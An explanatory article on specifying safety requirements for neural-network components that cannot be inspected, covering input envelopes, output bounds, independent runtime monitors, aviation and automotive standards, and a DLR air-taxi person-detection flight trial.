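# Writing safety requirements for neural-network components that cannot be inspected: input limits, output limits and independent monitors

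## Why a neural network needs a different kind of safety requirement

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that are hard to write explicit rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image or a tumour in a scan, and in some of these tasks a wrong output can injure people.

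A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do, or must never do, to keep people from harm. For ordinary software, engineers write code to carry out each requirement and then check the code against it. This method does not work for a learned component, which is a part of a system made up of a trained model and the processing of its inputs and outputs. Nobody can tell from the model's weights what the component will do on the next input, so its requirements have to be about things an outsider can observe.

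### From hazard to tested code

Ordinary safety engineering starts from a hazard. For cars, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines a hazard as an event or state of the system that can lead to a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. A simpler example is a shower with an electronic mixer that blends hot and cold water, where the hazard is water hot enough to scald.

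Engineers turn the hazard into a "shall" statement: the mixer shall close the hot valve whenever the water is above 43 °C or the temperature sensor has failed. A programmer writes one conditional line that does this and records which requirement it serves. These records, called traceability, let engineers find the code for each requirement and the requirement for each piece of code, so they can spot a function that nobody asked for.

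Standards use structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run, to judge whether there are enough tests. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. One test with water at 50 °C achieves that for the shower line. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. The shower line needs three tests to meet it: hot water with a working sensor, cool water with a failed sensor, and cool water with a working sensor.

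Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) write in *Final Report AFE 87*, a study by aerospace companies, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that this effort supports two claims together, that the software does what the requirements demand and that it does nothing else. They also point out that aviation safety assessments assign no failure rate to software. The assessments rely instead on the assumption that sufficiently rigorous development keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard.

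### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the mixer's code with a network trained on a million recorded showers. The network has learned to adjust the valves before a flushed toilet upsets the water pressure, and it may well hold the temperature better than the old code did. But there is no longer a line of code that implements the 43 °C requirement.

The old rule covered every temperature above 43 °C, including those nobody had recorded, while the recordings cover only the cases they contain. Salay and Czarnecki use this contrast to argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A training set is incomplete, it is not guaranteed to represent future inputs, and the dangerous cases are often rare. Successful training does not verify the network either, because training fits the network to those same examples. For some tasks, nobody can write a complete rule.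 Engineers turned to learning from examples to detect pedestrians, for instance, because nobody can state exactly which shapes in an image are pedestrians. A network can also fit its examples by relying on an irrelevant feature. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

Traceability is also lost. An engineer can print out every weight and connection, but, as Redman and colleagues observe, the printout does not describe the intended behaviour. All the weights together determine what the network does near the 43 °C limit, so an engineer cannot identify the part that serves that requirement, or find a part that serves no requirement.

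Code coverage also fails as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Each neuron, the basic unit of the network, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The software repeats this arithmetic for every neuron on every input, so one test case can yield 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

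MC/DC can't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested either, for reasons that depend on the activation function. A neuron with a smooth function such as the arctangent contains no branches, and *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) points out that one test then satisfies the criterion. The common ReLU function passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so every neuron contains a branch and each extra neuron doubles the number of possible branch combinations. Redman and colleagues discuss an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and only 300 hidden neurons. It has up to 2^300 combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is far too many to test.

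Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates several redesigned metrics, including four variants of MC/DC based on how neurons in one layer influence those in the next. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) objects that a condition in ordinary code represents a situation its programmer had in mind, whereas engineers cannot dictate what a neuron represents and can at best guess afterwards. Better metrics do not remove this problem, so high neuron coverage may be weak evidence that the tests cover a wide range of situations.

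Salay and Czarnecki studied ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, whose software part lists 83 methods. They checked which verification and testing methods an engineer could still use without a readable implementation or without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do, because inspections and walkthroughs are ruled out. If the implementation is readable but there is no specification, about half of each still apply. These percentages don't measure how many faults each method would find. They still give a practical reason to work on the specification even when the network will stay opaque, since a team that has one can use nearly all of the standard's testing methods.

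A safety requirement for a neural network has to state how often the component may be wrong and what happens when it is. Ordinary software requirements omit this, on the assumption that rigorous development keeps errors out. That assumption is no longer supported for learned components, which the National Academies found to have significant error rates.

### Three meanings of "black box"

A black box is a component that engineers judge only by its inputs and outputs. People use the term for three different situations, and the differences affect what engineers can require.

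Sometimes the supplier withholds the model's weights and training data. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, receives only a sealed file or a connection to a remote service. Because this obstacle is commercial, the integrator can remove part of it through a purchase agreement that requires a description of the training data, test results for stated operating conditions, and notice before any change of model.

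In other cases the integrator holds every weight and still cannot interpret them. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses "black box" in this sense in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, attributing the problem to the models' complexity and nature. Holding the weights still lets the integrator freeze the version, compute how much small changes in the input alter the output and, for some networks, prove mathematically that certain inputs never lead to certain outputs. A company that pays a supplier for access to a model's weights gains these options but still has no explanation of how the model reaches its outputs.

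The term can also describe an integrator's decision to claim nothing from the component's internals, however readable they are, and to base the safety argument on the parts around it. Redman and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind, which guards a safe boundary for the whole system regardless of how the machine learning inside works. Retraining the network does not invalidate such an argument, because it never relied on the old network's weights, but the surrounding parts have to be good enough to support it.

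### The envelope, bound and monitor contract

In all three situations the requirement can take the same form, a contract in two clauses:

> If the input lies in envelope E, the output stays within bound B, except with probability at most p. If the input leaves E or the output leaves B, a monitor detects it and the system is safe within time T.

For an input x and an output y, the first clause is P(y ∉ B | x ∈ E) ≤ p.

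The input envelope E is the full set of operating conditions and input properties for which the requirements hold. Aviation and road standards call its main part the operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the ODD as the conditions under which the component must operate as expected. The bound B is an output constraint, a testable limit on what the component may output. A monitor is a separate function that observes inputs, outputs or the state of the system during operation and raises a flag when the component should not be trusted. The system then switches to the fallback, which is a simpler function or a safe state.

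For the shower, with invented figures, the contract might look like this:

| Term | Shower with a learned mixer |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Water hot enough to scald reaches the bather |
| Envelope E | Cold supply at 5–25 °C, hot supply at 50–60 °C, both at 1–5 bar |
| Bound B | Mixed water no hotter than 43 °C |
| Probability p | One breach per million control decisions |
| Monitor | A second thermometer at the outlet, gauges on both supply pipes, a few lines of ordinary code |
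| Fallback | A spring that shuts the hot valve when the monitor cuts its power |
| Time T | Half a second |

The old "shall" statement moves from the controller to the monitor, where a programmer can again write it as one conditional line, trace it and test it. Redman and colleagues say the point of such an architecture is that engineers can develop the monitor and the fallback under existing standards, even though the guarded function does not fit those standards.

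The value of p is meaningful only with a unit, such as per decision or per shower. If the network makes ten decisions a second, it makes 3,000 in a five-minute shower. One breach per million decisions is then 0.003 breaches per shower, so a household of three that showers daily, about 1,100 showers a year, should expect roughly three breaches a year. At one breach per million showers, the same household should expect one in about 900 years. If a supplier and an integrator both sign "one in a million" without stating the unit, the breach rates they have in mind can differ by a factor of 3,000.

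If the network's output breaches B, the monitor and the spring can still prevent a scald. Staying inside B does not make the network good at its job. Water at 30 °C satisfies the bound but is too cold for a bather who asked for 38 °C. Salay and Czarnecki note that safety requirements are only a subset of everything a component has to do, and the contract covers only that subset. The limit p does not apply outside E. If the boiler sends water at 75 °C, only the gauge on the hot pipe and the spring protect the bather.

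The shower is an easy case because a thermometer, which is cheap and simpler than the network, can measure whether the output has left B. A pedestrian detector has no such instrument, since a simple device that could tell whether it had missed someone would make the detector unnecessary. Redman and colleagues accept that their system-level monitor works only where conventional avionics could also perform the function. Much of the interest in machine learning is in functions that conventional technology cannot perform. Checking the envelope raises a similar problem. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system for freeways in good weather, which may need computer vision to check for fog, and that check would make errors of its own.

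### Whether outside limits are enough

Regulators and engineers disagree about how much a safety case can rely on such a contract. EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess", meaning the system's ability to give people understandable, reliable, relevant and timely information about how it reaches its results. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about the model, while pilots and controllers need information they can use during operation. EASA concedes that applicants may not always be able to make a system explainable enough. They must then judge whether the shortfall calls for an extra layer of protection, such as an output monitor that can switch to a traditional backup system. Under EASA's approach, this layer can compensate for limited explainability but not for gaps in the safety assessment itself.

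The example of the bear and the snow is the best argument on this side. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the bears in them also stand in snow, so a network that detects snow instead of bears passes the test. The National Academies conclude that engineers need to see which parts of an image drive a prediction. But they also name a remedy that doesn't require inspecting the network, which is to change the background and check whether the prediction changes.

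The FAA puts more emphasis on the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that a joint European and American standard now being prepared focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model. The FAA has described characteristics on which applicants would base their requirements, including expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input, and completeness of the data. Applicants can assess all of these without interpreting the network's weights.

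The avionics company Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It submitted the network's design and operating conditions, an account of its training, and test results against its requirements, and the FAA agreed a means of compliance on that basis. The case shows that a regulator will accept this sort of evidence, but the stakes were low because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. For more dangerous functions, Redman and colleagues cite an older argument by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli that testing alone cannot practically establish the necessary confidence. Anyone who gives up on explaining the network therefore needs a monitor as well as tests. Redman and colleagues judged that a monitor could keep such a system adequately safe if it detects and intercepts out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough.

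In practice the two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests. EASA's chapter on explainability for developers and investigators requires the same checks as the contract: the system must be able to monitor whether its inputs lie within the ODD, its outputs lie within performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. The FAA expects applicants to show that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, so oversight without understanding may be enough.

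Explainability is nevertheless moving from guidance towards regulation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA opened the consultation on its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's key elements, along with technical robustness and safety risk mitigation. EASA's newest draft guidance (2026) extends to operations with no human user present. An explanation can still help the engineers and investigators of such a system, but no one is present to read it within time T.

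How much an explanation of the network adds to safety depends on the function. Where a simple instrument can check the limit and a fallback can act in time, as in the shower, an explanation helps engineers improve the network but adds little to the bather's protection. The case for looking inside is much stronger for the pedestrian detector, where outside checks are weakest. However, EASA describes explanation methods as an area of current research, and identifying the pixels that drove a past detection does not reveal which pedestrians the network will miss in future.

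## Settling the component's role and the rules it falls under

The contract for the shower was written for a network whose commands go straight to the valves. The manufacturer could instead have the network display a suggested setting for the bather to dial in, or add a few lines of ordinary code to reject any command that would make the water too hot. The network would make the same mistakes in each design, but a different share of them would reach the bather, so the manufacturer could accept a different error rate.

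A team writing requirements therefore starts by deciding how much authority the learned component gets. The component can advise a person, who decides whether to follow the advice. It can act subject to a checker, which is a monitor that tests each proposed output against a safety rule and can veto it before it takes effect. Or it can act unchecked. The team also has to grade the severity of the harm a wrong output could cause, because aviation regulators currently accept learned components only up to a certain severity.

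### Advice, vetoed action and unchecked action

In this example with invented figures, a hospital pump delivers a painkiller into a vein, and a network proposes the dose for each hour. The hospital tolerates one harmful dose in 100,000 decisions. A nurse who reviews every proposal notices nine out of ten harmful ones, while a checker that computes a maximum dose from the patient's weight stops 99 out of 100. The rate of harmful doses is the network's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that get past the safeguard. Dividing 1 in 100,000 by that share gives the highest error rate the hospital can accept from the network.

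| Authority of the network | Safeguard | Harmful proposals that get past it | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A nurse reviews each dose | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Action with a veto | A checker enforces a maximum dose | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unchecked action | None | All | 1 in 100,000 |

Here, a network that gives advice may make only a tenth of the errors that the checker would allow, even though advice looks like the most modest role. The nurse's figure is also hard to trust. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, a nurse who reviews 20 doses a shift sees one about every 500 shifts, which is more than two years of work. A trial in which every third proposal is wrong will probably overstate how many the same nurse catches on the ward. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much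 or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The agency wants that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover.

The checker's figure of 99 in 100 also needs scrutiny. A weight-based maximum dose stops a tenfold overdose, but it passes a dose that is normal for the patient's weight and dangerous because their kidneys are failing. If most of the network's errors are of that second kind, the checker will stop far fewer than 99 in 100. The team has to measure the share of errors it stops using errors the network actually makes, because those an engineer invents for the test tend to be the ones the rule was written to catch.

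The choice of authority also determines which other requirements the team has to write. If the component advises a person, the requirements cover what that person sees, what they can compare it with and how long they have to respond. Under EASA's March 2024 guidance, applicants list the end users with their responsibilities and expected training, and describe who does which task, including when the system is not performing as expected. If a wrong output does harm within half a second, a person cannot step in quickly enough to prevent it, so the component cannot be used as an adviser. If a checker can veto the component's outputs, it needs a rule that ordinary code can evaluate, a fallback to switch to and a limit on how often it may veto correct outputs. If the component acts unchecked, the team has to show from evidence about the network alone that it meets the 1 in 100,000 requirement.

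EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for use) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that verification in a safety-related activity, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

EASA also sorts AI systems by authority, but its scale follows the role of the human user:

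- At Level 0, the system gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to a decision.
- At Level 1, it assists a person who makes every decision and carries out every action.
- At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person safeguarding it remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B).

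Under these definitions, adding a checker written in ordinary code does not change a system's level. A drone that picks its own landing site with nobody watching is at Level 3B whether or not a checker can veto the site. A system that recommends an altitude for the pilot to dial in is at Level 1. If it sets the altitude itself once the pilot presses "accept", EASA's wording puts it at Level 2, because the system carries out the action.

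### Assurance levels and the regulators' ceilings

A component's authority does not determine how severe its failures are, because even a component that only gives advice can cause deaths, and some unchecked actions are harmless. Engineers express severity as an assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development and evidence must be. In aviation, they choose the level by doing a functional hazard assessment, in which they examine what would happen if each function failed or misled the crew. A catastrophic outcome requires level A, a hazardous one B, a major one C and a minor one D. Level E applies when failure has no effect on safety.

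Road vehicles and medical devices use letter grades in the opposite order from aviation. ISO 26262 grades road-vehicle functions from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, runs from A up to C. A car-parts supplier who sees "level A" in an aircraft maker's specification could mistake the most demanding level for the least demanding and do too little work, so a requirement should name the scale along with the letter.

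Under its March 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at level A or B, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D or below. The agency explains that operational experience is still limited and that no anticipated means of compliance is available yet for some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

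The joint European and American standard has the same upper limit for aircraft. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, will publish it as ED-324, and SAE International, its American counterpart, will publish it as ARP6983. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release covers only levels C and D because the working group, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

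The standard and EASA's guidance set different upper limits for air traffic systems, which are graded on numbered scales where 1 is the strictest. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation based on the seventh draft, puts the upper limit at software assurance level 2 on one scale and assurance level 3 on the other. EASA's guidance excludes both grades, so a supplier could fully follow the standard for an air traffic tool at either grade and still find that EASA will not accept it.

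The draft also leaves out human factors. This may matter little for a component that acts on its own, but the safety of an adviser depends largely on how the person uses its advice. A team building an adviser therefore has to take its human-factors requirements from elsewhere, such as EASA's guidance, which has a long chapter on the subject.

Teams whose function is graded above the ceiling will look for an architecture that lowers the grade. In conventional avionics, engineers may develop a part less rigorously if an independent part guards against its failures. Suppose a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the taxiway, and the hazard assessment puts the function at level B. The team might add a conventional monitor at level B and propose to develop the network at level C.

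EASA's guidance rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues read this broadly to mean that a network gets no relief merely for being part of a larger system, and that developers must apply the full rigour of its assigned level. EASA ties that level to the safety criticality of the application, so a monitor outside the component might reduce the criticality of what the network does, and with it the assigned level. A team that depends on this argument should find out whether the authority accepts it before committing to the design.

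EASA's newest draft, *Proposed Issue 03* of its Concept Paper, may offer another way to lower the required assurance level. It includes a "net safety benefit", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters. If an applicant demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower the level by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor. Certification has traditionally covered only what happens when a system fails, so this would be the first time that accidents a system prevents count in its favour. Applicants would also have to estimate those accidents, which is harder than counting a network's errors on a test set.

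### The Collins Aerospace cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace kept its first project well below the limit. A conventional algorithm can work out the best cruising altitude but needs heavy computation, so Collins used a compact neural network for its Recommended Cruise Level function. The function was rated level D because it only advises the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, write that the company deliberately chose such a harmless function. This let Collins and the FAA concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much risk.

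The FAA has not written detailed certification rules for learned components. Where existing rules do not settle a question, it uses issue papers to record how an applicant will show compliance. Collins began with a white paper on the network's design, training and test results. The paper described how the company had collected and curated the datasets, and which tools and parameter choices it had used in training.

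The issue paper that the FAA then approved applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not grant relief just because the network was only a software subcomponent.

The old algorithm probably made the network easier to test than most. Engineers can run a slow algorithm on the ground for as many inputs as they like and compare its answers with the network's. A pedestrian detector has no such algorithm to compare against, so people have to label every test image. The case is therefore good evidence that existing FAA processes can handle a network that imitates a known calculation, but weaker evidence about networks that do what no conventional program can.

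The requirements would change if Collins connected the same network, with its weights unchanged, to the autopilot. A wrong output could then send the aircraft into another aircraft's altitude before the pilot reacted. Engineers would have to repeat the hazard assessment, and the result could well be above level D. They would probably add a checker that compares each recommended altitude with the air traffic clearance and with the maximum altitude for the aircraft's current weight. Both comparisons are simple enough for ordinary code. The system would move from Level 1 to Level 2 or 3 under EASA's scheme.

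### Where the aviation texts stand

As of early December 2026, ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft. EUROCAE's WG-114 working group page gives 31 December 2026 as the target publication date. In August 2025 the committee had been aiming for June 2026 and still had about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot to work through. Three companion documents, on supporting information, use cases and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, an applicant can use the drafts to plan but cannot cite them as an accepted means of compliance.

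EASA is developing its own rules separately. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. A head of training quoted by Halldale lists the operational domain, the classification of AI systems, risk assessment and human-centred design among the notice's main subjects. These specifications are generic, but Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a second notice, planned for 2026, that would incorporate them into the regulations for each branch of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was moving toward such domain-specific requirements.

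EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The agency still called it a proposed issue in its September conference paper. It is non-binding guidance, but it shows where the rules are likely to go. It extends the March 2024 issue to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

According to the blog post, EASA treats the ODD in Issue 03 as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within conditions the applicant had declared. This makes the ODD's boundary one of the most important requirements in the file, because a vague boundary would let almost any output pass as expected behaviour.

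Issue 03's most far-reaching approach to monitoring is for systems that run without a human. Under "delegated oversight", an independent operational oversight system does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. The blog post presents this as one of EASA's ways to meet the AI Act's demand for effective human oversight. Delegated oversight also connects EASA's scale of authority more closely to the engineer's question of whether anything checks the component, since at Level 3 an independent technical system could take over part of the human's role.

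EASA also uses "monitoring" for a much slower process. Its conference paper suggests that authorities ask how an organisation detects degraded performance, data drift (a gradual change in the inputs), misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An operator can meet that request with recorded data and a monthly review. The monitor in the contract has to react within time T, which was half a second for the shower. A monthly review would show that the network had become less accurate, but it would not stop a burst of hot water. A requirement worded only as "the system shall be monitored" can therefore pass an audit without protecting anyone at the moment of failure.

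### Road vehicles, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Three documents matter most for cars, alongside ISO 26262. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when low sun blinds a camera that is working as designed. Most of a learned component's dangerous errors are of this kind. The manufacturer looks for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and gathers evidence that the vehicle meets them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. According to a clause list by the safety consultancy exida, its topics include data, safety analysis, measures during operation and the derivation of AI safety requirements.

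UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. The working group on ED-324/ARP6983 drew on UL 4600, so some of its ideas may reach aircraft.

Medical-device law starts from the intended use, which covers the patients, the condition and the users the device is meant for. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. This restriction serves as an input envelope, but the clinic has to enforce it rather than a sensor. Performance claims for such programs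 usually give sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

The EU AI Act applies across industries. For high-risk systems it requires risk management, suitable data, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

| Rules | Operating conditions | Performance | Detection during operation | Follow-up in service |
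|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Defined for the system, then in finer detail for the component | Requirements met at a stated level, including on new data | Checks on inputs, outputs and confidence | Recorded data for continuous safety monitoring |
| ISO 21448 | Conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour | The manufacturer's own risk criteria | Restricting the function or handing over to the driver | Field monitoring |
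| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derived safety requirements and matching data | Verification and validation of the AI system | Measures during operation | Measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | ODD, including what happens on leaving it | Argued in the safety case | Detection of faults and of ODD exits | Safety performance indicators |
| Medical-device rules | Intended use and patient group | Clinical evidence, often sensitivity and specificity | Risk controls chosen for the device | Post-market surveillance |
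| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Accuracy stated in the instructions | Human oversight and logs | Post-market monitoring |

None of these texts gives a general figure for how often a learned component may be wrong. They require the manufacturer to choose and defend a figure or criterion. Their requirements for monitoring a product in service are also more uniform than those for catching a single wrong output in time, so a team that copies its monitoring requirements from the medical rules or the AI Act will usually have to add its own detection time and fallback.

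How directly the AI Act applies depends on the product. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies its high-risk requirements directly to many medical devices, in addition to the device rules, so the maker of a diagnostic program has to read the Act itself. For aircraft and cars, the industry's regulators must take those requirements into account when they write their own rules. Article 108 sets this duty for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. An avionics supplier will therefore meet the Act mainly through EASA's specifications.

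The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, the November 2025 proposal behind the 2026 amendments, set later deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. This gives the maker of a diagnostic program up to a year more to settle the intended use, the accuracy claim and the form of human oversight.

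## Writing the input envelope

Once a team has settled the component's role and assurance level, it can write the first term of the contract, the envelope E. The permitted error rate p applies only inside E, so the team should exclude from E any conditions for which it has no evidence. But if it makes E too narrow, the monitor will keep switching to the fallback during ordinary operation.

### The system's domain and the component's domain

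EASA's March 2024 guidance defines one set of operating conditions for the whole system and another for the learned component alone. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the system "is specifically designed to function as intended", in line with a document that describes its use from the users' point of view. EASA defines the component's operational design domain (ODD) in almost the same words but requires more detail: a range and a distribution for each operating parameter, and any cases where the range allowed for one parameter depends on the value of another.

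EASA uses two domains because a description of the system's operating conditions (the OD) is usually too coarse for building a learned component. "Daylight" may be enough for a flight manual, but a team collecting training images needs to know how bright the images should be. The component's ODD can therefore include parameters that the OD lacks, such as the camera's contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges are often narrower than the OD's, because the component may perform well enough in only some of the conditions the system will meet. Occasionally a range is wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model.

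In road standards, by contrast, the ODD describes the whole driving system, which makes it the counterpart of the aviation OD, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out. A camera supplier who receives "the ODD" from a carmaker may be reading limits for the whole car, not the camera, so a requirement should name the system or component its envelope applies to.

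### Turning conditions into limits

EASA sets objectives for the ODD but does not prescribe how to write one. The *Formulating* paper, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a table with one row per condition and applies it to a collision-avoidance system whose neural networks advise pilots how to steer away from another aircraft.

The team first lists parameters by working through the situations in which people will use the system. The paper sorts these into scenery (whatever stays in place), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft and everything else that moves). For the component's own table, it adds a fourth group for influences from the rest of the system, such as errors in the satellite position. Each row is labelled "include" or "exclude", and the system must not operate in an excluded condition. EASA suggests that authorities ask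 applicants what the system should not be used for, and the exclusions help answer this. If a condition is not in the table, readers may assume that it does not affect the system, and the team has to check that this is true.

Next, the team gives each parameter a range and converts that range into the quantities the component receives as inputs. The collision-avoidance system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that gives vertical advice uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so they can approach each other vertically at up to 10,000 feet per minute. The network covers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead, so its ODD includes altitude differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction.

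The distribution is how often each value in the range is expected to occur. An error rate measured in testing applies in operation only if the inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose a detector makes errors on 1% of daytime images and 10% of dusk images. If 5% of the test images show dusk, the measured error rate is 1.45%. In a winter when 40% of landings take place at dusk, the rate rises to 4.6%, even though every image is still within its permitted range.

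Finally, the team records the parameters' dependencies and names the sensor that can check each limit. EASA wants experts on the component and experts on its integration into the system to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

The DLR table for the network that gives horizontal advice has 16 attributes by the paper's count, while an earlier ODD from the EASA research project MLEAP has six. The DLR table includes all six and adds, among others, the type of the other aircraft, which it restricts to airplanes. Without this restriction, the older ODD would also have admitted helicopters, even if the network had not been designed to avoid them.

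The extra rows make the envelope more precise, but the comparison does not test whether they make the network safer. The paper criticises the MLEAP version for omitting distributions, but its own tables give them only for parameters with a single fixed value and leave the rest until the data has been collected. The format cannot express dependencies between parameters, so it can state only the full range of each one. Three rows set the pilot's reaction time and each aircraft's satellite position error to zero. These are research simplifications, but taken literally they would put every flight with a human pilot outside the envelope.

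### Person detection for an air-taxi landing

Another DLR team tested an input envelope in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on an air taxi's landing pad. If it finds anyone, the aircraft must not land. The trials, at Cochstedt airport in Germany in October 2022, used a six-rotor drone as the air taxi and mannequins as the people.

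| Condition | System (OD) | Component (ODD) | Why it matters to the detector | How the system can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | From higher up, a person covers fewer pixels | Satellite altitude minus the terrain height on a map |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image | Velocity data from the flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Tilt changes how a person looks in the image | Attitude data from the flight controller |
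| Location | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Trees, streets and cars would complicate the background | Satellite position |
| Light | Daylight | Limits on image properties | Dark images hide detail | Brightness of the image |
| Weather | "Good" | No direct limit | Haze can hide distinct features | Colour saturation, as a partial clue |

The team also expressed image quality as four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, and saturation is the average strength of their colours. Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread, and stands in for contrast. It is calculated as H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, and the team divided the result by its maximum of 8. The fourth number is the share of pixels that a standard filter marks as edges.

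The drone made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the component's limits, with some at altitudes of 80 m and 10 m, some at 15 m/s, and some with the camera tilted by 45°. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand and compared the detector's output with the labels. Over all flights, precision (the share of reported people who were really there) was 0.74 and recall (the share of people present whom the detector found) was 0.51. Within the ODD's limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

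The envelope excluded many images on which the detector did badly, but 50 m may not be the right upper limit. The only flight above it was at 80 m, and the detector might still work at 60 m or already struggle at 48 m. The team chose its limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. A team that has to defend a limit could measure recall at several altitudes and set the limit where recall falls below the requirement. EASA similarly suggests that a team could stop refining the ODD once the component meets its performance requirements.

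Inside the envelope, the detector still missed about one person in eight in each image. Some of these misses may be less serious than they sound, because a detection counted only if the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box was at least half of the area they covered together. The detector can process up to 15 images a second, so it may find a person in the next image. But the team can't treat each image as an independent chance to detect someone, because successive images look much alike and whatever hid the person in one may hide them in all the others.

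On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Altitude, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so an envelope based on those alone would have accepted every image. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value fell. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and was never below 0.1 on the other flights in the comparison, so a threshold between those values would catch this fault. However, a lighter smear on the lens might produce an edge value between them, and a sharp image of a bare surface could also have few edges.

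### The last 20 metres of the landing

An air taxi has to land, but the detector's envelope ends 20 m above the ground. At a descent speed of 2 m/s, the aircraft spends its last ten seconds outside the envelope. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 m in that time, enough to reach the middle of a landing pad that was empty when the detector last produced a usable output.

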